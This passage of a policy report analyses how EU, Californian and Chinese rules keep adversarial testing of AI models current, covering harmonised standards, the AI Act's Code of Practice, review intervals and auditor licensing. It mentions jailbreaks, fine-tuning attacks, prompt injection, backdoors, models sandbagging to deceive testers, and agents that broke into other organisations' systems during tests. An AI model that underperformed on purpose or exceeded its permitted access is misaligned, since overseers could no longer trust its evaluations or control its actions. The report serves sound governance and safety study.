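*Meroni* matters most when an undated reference makes a standard compulsory. A committee that decides which attacks matter, and how hard testers must try, is making policy choices as well as technical ones. Harmonised standards raise the same issue to a lesser degree. The case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* explains that, since 1985, EU product laws have often set only the essential requirements and left the technical detail to private standards bodies. Medzmariashvili's *Opening the ECJ’s Door to Harmonised European Standards?* discusses whether the EU may lawfully delegate rule-making to them in this way.

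The usual defence of a law that relies on technical standards is that it delegates nothing, because the standards are voluntary. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly supported and partly weakened this defence in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). James Elliott had bought crushed rock for a building in Dublin under a contract that required the rock to meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, and the floors later cracked. The Court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, because it determines whether a product benefits from the presumption of conformity. The Court said the standard has legal effects even though manufacturers may prove compliance by other means. But it also emphasised that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting, and that a standard has no legal effect until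 the Commission publishes the reference. An undated reference would remove this last check, because later versions of the standard would apply without a new publication.

Defenders of the system read the judgment narrowly. The *Legal Opinion on the European System of Harmonised Standards* (2024) argues that the phrase "part of Union law" concerned only the Court's power to interpret standards when national courts ask it to. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, expects the judgment to draw European courts deeper into technical standards. The narrow reading has been harder to defend since 2024, when the Court again relied on harmonised standards being part of Union law, this time in a dispute about access to documents.

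In *James Elliott*, the standard specified a test for sulphur, and the Irish court asked whether only that test could prove a breach of contract. The Court of Justice answered that the standard did not bind the national court on the method of proof or on when to test, because the directive governed market access, not contract disputes. By analogy, a chatbot developer could pass every attack in a harmonised standard, sell its product lawfully, and still lose a contract case to a customer who used a newer attack to prove a breach.

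### Who gets to read the standard

Many standards bodies sell their standards. If the law relies on one, people may have to pay to find out what the law requires. Bremer found that the American toy standard cost $71 and its European equivalent about $379.

In 2022 the Court of Justice considered an EU tobacco directive that specified the test methods for cigarette emissions by citing ISO standards by number, without dates. A Dutch foundation complained that the machines underestimated what smokers inhale, because smokers' fingers cover tiny ventilation holes in the filter. The Court upheld the references but held that the standards could bind the general public only if the EU had published them in the Official Journal. They could bind companies without such publication, because companies could obtain them through national standards bodies. The missing dates were not the basis for the ruling.

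*Public.Resource.Org*, decided in March 2024, went further on access. The Commission had refused to give two non-profit organisations four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards formed part of EU law and people must be able to learn what the law requires of them. In *ECJ* (2024), a notice on the judgment, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC responded that it left copyright in the standards intact.

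Americans have also argued over public access to standards incorporated into law. In *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), the Office of the Federal Register declined a request from petitioners to approve only standards that were free online. It said that it had no authority to do so, and that such a rule might force agencies to write their own standards. Instead, it required agencies to summarise the material and explain how people could get it. In 2023, a federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that federal regulations had incorporated, because its non-commercial copying was fair use.

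These access rules constrain both dated and undated references. They also affect how quickly a standard can change, since sales often pay for revisions. In 2010, about $35 million of ASTM's $54 million revenue came from publications. In 2012, Congress barred the American pipeline safety agency from citing any standard that was not free online. Bremer reports that by that autumn the agency had not worked out how to complete a rule update already under way.

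Free access to standards also creates a problem for adversarial tests, because some of them work only while their contents stay secret. If a harmonised standard contained the prompts, the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment would make it difficult to withhold them from the developers whose models they test. A drafter could put the classes of attack and the scoring method in the standard and leave the prompts to a testing body, which could replace them without amending the standard.

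## How does the European Union require adversarial testing of AI, and when are the methods reviewed?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines several of these techniques, including a state-of-the-art clause for developers of the most capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply with that clause until European standards are ready. Each company that signs the Code writes its own test procedures and must assess them at least once a year. The EU institutions have scheduled reviews too, but those in the Act mostly concern which systems it covers and how well the authorities enforce it, and none is specifically about test methods.

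### One sentence in Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to companies that put "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" on the EU market. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, as the models behind chatbots do. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

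These companies must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and misuse, according to The Star's summary, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

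The purpose of the testing limits what a developer must test under Article 55. In one hypothetical attack, a company's agent corrupts another company's agent while they negotiate a price. A developer could reasonably leave this attack out of its tests if it would only cost a few customers money, but would probably have to include it if attackers could use it to turn thousands of agents against a payment network.

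The terms "standardised" and "state of the art" can also conflict. A protocol becomes standard after many people have agreed on it, but the strongest attacks are often newly tailored to a particular defence. A developer that ran only a well-established benchmark might meet the "standardised" requirement but not the "state of the art" one.

The Commission cannot add a list of attacks to Article 55 by delegated act, because Article 97 lets it change or supplement the computing threshold this way but not the testing duty. It can therefore change who has to test more easily than what a test must contain. The threshold may need attention first. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, includes a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, but cited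 estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

### From the Act to the Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code. The work began in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and judged it adequate that August. According to the Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

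A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55 until a harmonised standard exists. A company that follows neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the Code does not create a presumption that the company complies.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, further reduced the Code's potential force. The original Article 56, quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act and make it generally valid across the EU. The amendment removed that power because, according to the recitals reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval. The Commission can no longer extend the Code this way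 to companies that refuse to sign, but it can replace the Code without amending an implementing act.

### What a test involves

Measure 3.2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It lists red teaming as one of several methods, along with benchmarks and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. Appendix 3 describes how to carry out the evaluations in a full risk assessment, which a company must complete before releasing a model.

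When a developer tests whether its chatbot could help somebody make a biological weapon, the testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. They try to draw out its full ability, which the Code calls elicitation, for example by giving it more computing time, better tools or extra training. The testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and must test it with tools like those it will have in planned products. A company that plans to turn its chatbot into an agent that reads email must therefore also test it as an agent.

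Elicitation must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming. This partly addresses the problem of models recognising that they are being tested, although the Code lets developers choose the technique.

The testers also have to attack the safeguards. Under Measure 5.1, the safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and Appendix 3 requires state-of-the-art techniques for checking them. The Code's two examples of such pressure are jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and fine-tuning attacks, which remove the restrictions by training the model further. Testers must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

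The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Because these are outcomes, the list should age slowly, but the Code has no taxonomy of attacks, so two companies can use quite different ones and both comply. Each signatory must send the results that matter for understanding the risks to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The results may be hard to compare because the Code sets no common scoring method.

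Appendix 3 gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough evaluation time for most risks and methods. This is a guide, and a company using a familiar method could argue for less. Between full assessments, companies may run lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, that do not have to meet Appendix 3's standards.

Independent evaluators must also test the model before release, with two exceptions. A company is exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already shown to be safe. It is also exempt if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, unless the first exception applies, it must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more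 than 30 business days. Outsiders find many new attacks, so this access may keep tests as current as any scheduled review would.

### Better than best practice

The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". This second definition is close to the German court's reading in the Kalkar case, and it means that a developer can't defend an old test merely by showing that its competitors use it.

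In published tests, the MetaSecAlign defence held against fixed attacks but not against adapted ones. A developer that now tested a similar defence with fixed attacks alone could have trouble describing its test as state of the art.

The Code is less strict about the safeguards themselves, which must be "appropriate". Under the glossary, they can follow best practice, the state of the art or something newer, provided that they are suitable and necessary. A signatory must therefore attack its model with the newest techniques but may defend it with established ones if they withstand the attacks. This seems sensible, since weak tests can miss flaws in the safeguards.

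As an exception to the strict standard, the Code's recitals allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A company must also be able to justify its choice of method to the AI Office on request. Over time, those justifications could show the Office where companies disagree about the state of the art.

### Who reviews what, and when

The table includes reviews that have little to do with testing, because their names can suggest otherwise.

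| Subject of the review | Who acts | When | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's report on its model (Code, Measure 7.6) | The company | Every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions; sooner if its case for the model's safety no longer holds | A new assessment and an updated report to the AI Office |
| A company's safety framework (Code, Measure 1.3) | The company | Every 12 months after release, or sooner on reasonable grounds | Any update needed, without undue delay and with a log of changes |
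| How well codes of practice work (Act, Article 56) | The Commission and the AI Board of member states | "Regularly" | The Commission publishes its assessment of their adequacy |
| The text of the Code (Commission policy) | The AI Office | At least every two years | Nothing fixed; the Office may facilitate an update |
| The Commission's delegated powers (Act, Article 97) | The Commission, then Parliament and the Council | Report due nine months before each five-year period ends | The powers continue unless Parliament or the Council objects |
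| High-risk uses and banned practices (Article 112(1)) | The Commission | Every year | Findings go to Parliament and the Council |
| High-risk categories, transparency duties and supervision (Article 112(2)) | The Commission | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | A report |
| The AI Office's powers and resources (Article 112(5)) | The Commission | By 2 August 2028 | A report |
| Standards on energy-efficient models (Article 112(6)) | The Commission | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | A public report |
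| Voluntary codes of conduct (Article 112(7)) | The Commission | By 2 August 2028, then every three years | An evaluation |
| The whole Act (Article 112(3)) | The Commission | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | A public report, with a proposal to amend the Act "where appropriate" |
| Enforcement of the Act (Article 112(13)) | The Commission | By 2 August 2031 | A report, with a proposal "where appropriate" |

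A company's framework describes how it assesses and reduces risks. The company must assess whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework will suit its models over the next 12 months. Grounds for doing this assessment early include serious incidents, near misses, and safeguards that have become, or probably will become, materially less effective. The test results are in the company's model report.

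Measure 7.6 includes an event trigger, an occurrence that requires a review before its scheduled date. A company must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. One of the Code's examples is a development that materially improves "the state of the art of model evaluation methods", which could include a new way to attack models. The company should make the update within a reasonable time, but the Code doesn't specify a number of days.

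Suppose a signatory releases a model on 1 January 2027 and a researcher publishes a new class of attack on 1 March. Finding that the attack gets past the model's safeguards against cyber attacks would give the company grounds to reassess the model, but it may never find this out if it doesn't try the attack. The six-month update may not help either, because the Code waives it when the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. If the update is waived, the next scheduled chance to notice the problem would be the framework assessment, due by 1 January 2028.

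The Code handles changes to the model better. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new report, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. But this applies only if the company judges the change to be material. A company that looked only at capability benchmarks could easily have thought the point release of Fable 5 too minor to reassess, even though adaptive attacks succeeded more often against it.

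### The two-year review of the Code

The AI Office's two-year interval for reviewing the Code of Practice comes from the European Commission's published answers about the Code and, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, from the Commission's 2025 opinion on its adequacy. The Act does not set this interval. Article 56 requires the Commission and the AI Board to monitor and evaluate codes of practice regularly, and tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate their review "as appropriate", particularly as new standards emerge. Missing a review deadline would therefore probably be embarrassing but not unlawful.

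Technological developments, changes in the risks or experience with the Act can justify an update. The AI Office may propose a streamlined procedure for updates, and the experts who led the drafting wanted regular updates and a way to make emergency ones. Between updates, the Office can issue guidance.

A revision of the Code would not bind signatories automatically. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the AI Office will invite them to sign the updated Code and that a signatory may withdraw at any time. A company that disliked a stricter test could decline to sign, but it would still have to comply with Article 55. Whether it could keep relying on the old edition would probably depend on whether the Commission still considered that edition adequate. The AI Office therefore can't demand much more than the largest developers will accept unless it is prepared to challenge them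 under the Act itself.

### What Article 112 leaves out

Regulation 2026/1744 changed the articles on either side of Article 112 but not Article 112 itself, so the text on the European Commission's *Article 112* page is still current.

The AI Act's annual review covers which uses of AI count as high-risk and which practices are banned. The 2026 amendment added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The recital introducing the ban refers to the annual review, but it attributes the change to developments in technology and society and mentions no findings, so it is weak evidence that the review works.

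The AI Act's scheduled reviews cover test methods indirectly. The reports due in August 2028 must pay attention to harmonised standards, and the review of the whole Act due in 2029 could cover Article 55. The review of "codes of conduct" concerns voluntary commitments for lower-risk systems, not the Code of Practice.

In all these cases the Commission must carry out a review, but it decides whether to propose a change. Parliament and the Council would have to approve any proposal before it altered the Act. Under Article 97, the delegated powers continue for another five years if nobody objects, whereas a sunset clause would end them unless they were renewed.

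### High-risk systems and the late standards

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, and to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. These systems include software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in medical devices.

Article 15 of the Act does list some types of attack. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. These broad classes resemble the ones that hardly changed between NIST's two editions. They fit predictive systems well, but it is less clear how they apply to an agent that follows instructions planted in a web page, because the agent may interpret the page correctly and still do the wrong thing. A court could read "inputs designed to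 make a model err" widely enough to cover this. If it did not, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act, since the Commission has no delegated power over Article 15.

The practical detail was supposed to come from harmonised standards, which carry a presumption of conformity under Article 40. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce them by April 2025. The work ran late, and Regulation 2026/1744 gives this delay and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

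The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are products or parts of products already under EU safety law. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's proposal to make the start depend on whether standards were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates. Companies will have to comply even if the standards are late again, although the Commission can adopt common specifications instead.

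The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on time, in August 2025, without any harmonised standard. The Code took about a year to write. This suggests that a state-of-the-art clause with a code takes less time to put into effect than requirements that depend on formal standards. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standards, because the Code had to suit perhaps a dozen sophisticated companies, while the high-risk standards have to work for thousands of firms in many industries.

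Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the duties but kept the review dates, which also weakened the first reviews. When the Commission reports on standards and supervision in August 2028, it will have eight months' experience of the rules for high-risk uses and no experience of the rules for products. Under the original dates, it would have had two years' experience of the rules for high-risk uses and one year's experience of the rules for products.

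A further concession covers systems already on the market. A company that starts selling a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting Article 15 unless it significantly changes the design. If the system is intended for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030. The discovery of a new kind of attack does not end the exemption.

### Enforcement since August 2026

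The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model for its own evaluations, require a company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and restrict or recall the model. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use these powers when dialogue is not enough.

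The AI Office used the first of its investigatory powers within weeks. According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, it sent formal requests for information on 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and divides them into two sets. One concerned security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office may evaluate a model itself, which would show what it considers a state-of-the-art test.

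In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Euronews linked the requests to incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The requests cover the same subjects as those sent in August, so they may be the same ones, or they may be later. Both companies had already given the Commission documents voluntarily, but the Office considered the documents insufficient.

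Both incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing unless a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

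Whether companies must report accidents during adversarial tests matters for reviews of the methods as well as for fines. These accidents are among the best evidence of how such tests go wrong. If companies don't have to report them, reviewers will see only the ones that companies choose to disclose.

The Office has other sources of evidence. A panel of 60 independent experts now advises it, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of a lead scientific adviser whose work includes model testing. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting complained that nobody at the Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development. By 16 November 2026 the Office was doing at least some of this work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office had presented a survey of recent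 capabilities and incidents to the Act's advisory forum. Staffing may still be a constraint. The research group Pour Demain, whose report Lawfare cites, judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

By early December 2026 the European Commission had not published a revised Code and had only interpreted the existing text. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses how companies should read the commitment on who is responsible for managing risk, and offers a checklist. A similar report on Appendix 3 could clarify what counts as state-of-the-art testing without revising the Code.

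The first two-year review is due by July 2027, counting from the Code's publication. If the Office starts only then, and a revision takes as long as the original drafting did, the second edition will appear in the middle of 2028, three years after the first. Companies would then have to decide whether to sign it.

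## What do American states, China and other governments require?

Governments outside the European Union differ in whom they rely on to keep adversarial tests up to date. Under SB 53, California's main law on the most powerful AI models, each company chooses its own tests and reviews them at least once a year. A newer California law, SB 813, has a state agency decide which outside organisations are fit to assess AI systems, though companies don't have to hire them. A Chinese national standard specifies how many questions a test should contain, what score passes and how often a company should update the questions. Federal testing in the United States is voluntary, and Australia has announced compulsory rules but has not published a bill.

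| Rule | What is tested | Who sets the method | Who reviews the method | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Catastrophic risks from the most powerful models | The company | The company | At least once a year |
| SB 813, California | Any risk that a company pays an organisation to assess | The organisation, which shows its methods to the state when it applies | The organisation; the state reviews only its own criteria for approving organisations | "Regularly", for the state's criteria |
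| GB/T 45654-2025, China | Illegal, discriminatory and otherwise harmful output | The standard sets the numbers; the company writes the questions | The company updates the questions; the standards authorities review the standard | Monthly for the questions; generally within five years for the standard |
| US federal framework | Hacking ability, if the company agrees | Federal agencies, in a classified process | Not public | Not public |
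| Australian proposal | Serious risks from the most advanced models | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

### SB 53 and the company's own review

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed, with transparency in place of regulatory control. The law covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

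California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. CalMatters summarises these as incidents that kill at least 50 people, involve chemical or biological weapons, or cause over $1 billion in losses through theft or damage. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the framework must describe how the company uses national and international standards, assesses risk thresholds and reduces risks. The company must review and update the framework at least once a year. Before it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a report that includes the results of its safety assessments.

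California's SB 53 sets no minimum standard for tests. It requires a company to describe what it does and then do it, whereas companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised state-of-the-art evaluations. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish the required documents, makes false statements about its compliance or fails to report an incident. A company whose framework honestly described an old benchmark as its only adversarial test would probably avoid a penalty.

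If a researcher publishes the attack on negotiating agents on 1 March 2027, as in the earlier example, a large developer that reviewed its framework in January 2027 need not review it again until January 2028, and might then decide that the attack poses no catastrophic risk. If the developer released a substantially modified model in the meantime, it would have to publish a new report, but it could run the same tests as before.

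A serious argument for leaving so much to the companies starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence first. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. On this view, a company's yearly review is useful even if it changes little, because the state learns what companies are doing before it writes a rule. That works only if the published frameworks are detailed enough to compare, and *Trust but Verify* lists the right level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

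Reports of real incidents would help the state check the companies' claims, but the law requires few of them. Most kinds of reportable incident involve a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 mostly did less serious damage. Campaigners want the threshold lowered to cover such cases.

### What California itself reviews each year

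SB 53 also requires the state to conduct periodic reviews. Under Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and developments by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, then recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The State of California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official schedule of reports, lists a due date for every January until 2039.

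The clause is well made in some respects. It specifies the reviewer, the subject, the deadline and the recipient of the report, and it lists what the Department must consider, including whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. But the Department can only recommend changes, and the legislature may ignore them. The clause also covers only who must comply, so the first annual report could describe the computing threshold in detail and never mention red teaming.

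It makes some sense to review the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, because it goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. SB 53 itself contains no test methods to review. But the companies' frameworks do describe methods, and the Department has no instruction to compare one year's frameworks with the next or to report that an industry-wide practice has fallen behind.

New York and Illinois have similar laws. Ziosi and colleagues trace both to California's SB 53, so these laws probably also leave the choice of tests largely to the companies. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

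### SB 813 and the people who do the testing

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation. An applicant sends the state's Government Operations Agency evidence of its qualifications, along with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. In deciding whether to designate the applicant, the agency must at least consider whether it can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses.

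The full text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to "regularly review" its requirements and criteria and revise them "as appropriate" to reflect new technology, changes in state law, industry standards and best practices. The clause specifies who does the review, what they review and roughly what evidence they consider. It does not require the agency to publish what a review finds. It also sets no interval, so an agency that reviewed its criteria every eight years could argue that it was doing so regularly.

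The duty to review regularly appears in a list of things that the agency must do "on or before January 1, 2028". Regular reviews can't be completed by a set date, so a court would presumably treat the duty as continuing, but the wording doesn't make clear when the first review is due.

The criteria concern the testers, so a reviewer could bring them fully up to date without examining any attacks. Each organisation has to keep its own methods current. Once a year, starting at least 12 months after its designation, it must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its standards and methods, with any changes to its funding, governance or application. It may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security. These summaries might show, for example, that an organisation was still testing chatbots in 2030 with attacks from 2027. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending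 or terminating designations that takes account of failures to adhere to "appropriate standards". This procedure may be more useful for keeping methods up to date than revising the criteria, because the agency can use it without waiting for a revision.

All of this applies only when a company chooses to hire such an organisation, because SB 813 expressly does not require developers to undergo audits. It does give them a mild incentive, since an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant to a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, though it does not decide the case. A court could therefore give an audit less weight if its methods were old.

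### What the August amendments removed

The bill once went much further. As late as July, it would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The commission's seven members would have included people from AI companies, academia, civil society and the auditing profession. They would have written two tiers of technical standards, one for the minimum needed to comply with state law and one for systems that went well beyond it. Independent experts could have submitted standards for the higher tier. The commission would have published the date of each standard's latest revision and could have run voluntary pilots to test whether the standards worked.

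On 24 August 2026 legislators amended the bill to remove the commission, both tiers of standards and the pilots, and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. They also narrowed the review clause, which had required the commission to review "standards, procedures, requirements and criteria" but set no interval. The new wording covers only requirements and criteria, so the bill no longer includes a duty to keep test standards current.

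An earlier version of the law would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Like a sunset clause, this would have required each body to justify its methods again every three years. The final law sets no term, so a designation lasts until somebody ends it.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the August cuts in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. It complained that the bill set no criteria for judging whether an applicant's benchmarks and methods were technically sound, and argued that the state should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what an audit should examine. Licensing testers before deciding on the test seems backwards, but few qualified evaluators exist, and a state that waited for a settled standard before approving any would have nobody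 to apply it.

After 24 August, legislators also changed the independence requirement for verification organisations, which could affect how hard the tests are. The 24 August text defined a verification organisation as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company it assesses. The final law drops the word "financial" and lets the organisation accept payment from the company at reasonable market rates, if the payment doesn't depend on the results. Evaluators already work this way. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. An evaluator who hopes for a second contract has some reason not to make the test much harsher the next year.

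### AB 1405 and the governor's order

Bauer-Kahan's own bill, AB 1405, became law on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. This is an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq, auditors must submit a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They must describe the audit's limitations in each report and keep their reports for at least ten years. They have 90 days to tell the agency about a change that makes their published registration details materially inaccurate. Whether a new set of attacks counts as such a change probably depends on how specific the published details are.

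California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, told the agency to speed up. The criteria for verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and the agency must set up the register of auditors and begin registering them by 1 December 2027. The order sets no interval for reviewing the criteria or the register. It required the agency to consult experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The agency had to consider several ideas, including placing verification organisations inside the largest developers' laboratories and having them check the frameworks that SB 53 requires.

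The resulting recommendations would restore much of what legislators had cut in August. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

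None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a bill passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. Legislators could bring it into force sooner with a two-thirds majority in both houses or through a special session. If they adopt baseline standards, they will have to decide again who reviews them and how often.

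### China's numbers

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The authorities issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, which does not bind companies by itself. But this one supports the government's system for filing and registering AI services, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to follow it.

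The standard lists 31 types of risk in generated content. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of the state and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include infringing intellectual property, disclosing private information and giving grossly inaccurate answers in services such as medical advice.

A company tests for these risks with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which should include at least 50 on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others. Those minimums add up to 1,130, and the company can distribute the rest as it likes. It also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions that the model should refuse to answer. The other contains questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender,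 age and health. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse everything, as it could if the test only counted harmful answers.

For the main test, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random for human review and at least 1,000 for automated review. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The company then draws at least 300 questions from each of the smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

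The company should update all three banks at least once a month. It should also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting prohibited content and update it at least once a week. No review interval in the EU's Code or California's laws is nearly this short.

A model that gives bad answers to 8% of the questions in the bank will meet the 90% mark on a 1,000-question check about 99 times in 100, while a model that gives bad answers to 12% will meet it only about 3 times in 100. The test can therefore separate a mediocre model from a slightly worse one. It gives almost no information about rare failures, and a model that gave 100 bad answers out of 1,000 would still comply.

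Those calculations also take the questions as given, but the company writes them. Ninety per cent on easy questions is a much lower bar than 90% on hard ones, and a company could make the test easier during a monthly update. The standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. That is good engineering, but a company that trained its model on the official test questions would be tuning it to known items. Monthly updates would reduce this problem only if the new questions differed enough from the old ones.

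The updates would not help much with the March 2027 attack on negotiating agents either, because testers send a question and judge the content of the answer. When one agent corrupts another during a negotiation, every message might be polite, lawful and free of all 31 risks. Other provisions in the standard could apply, such as continuous monitoring for malicious inputs and regular checks for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers), but the standard sets no numbers or intervals for them.

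### What changed between 2024 and 2025

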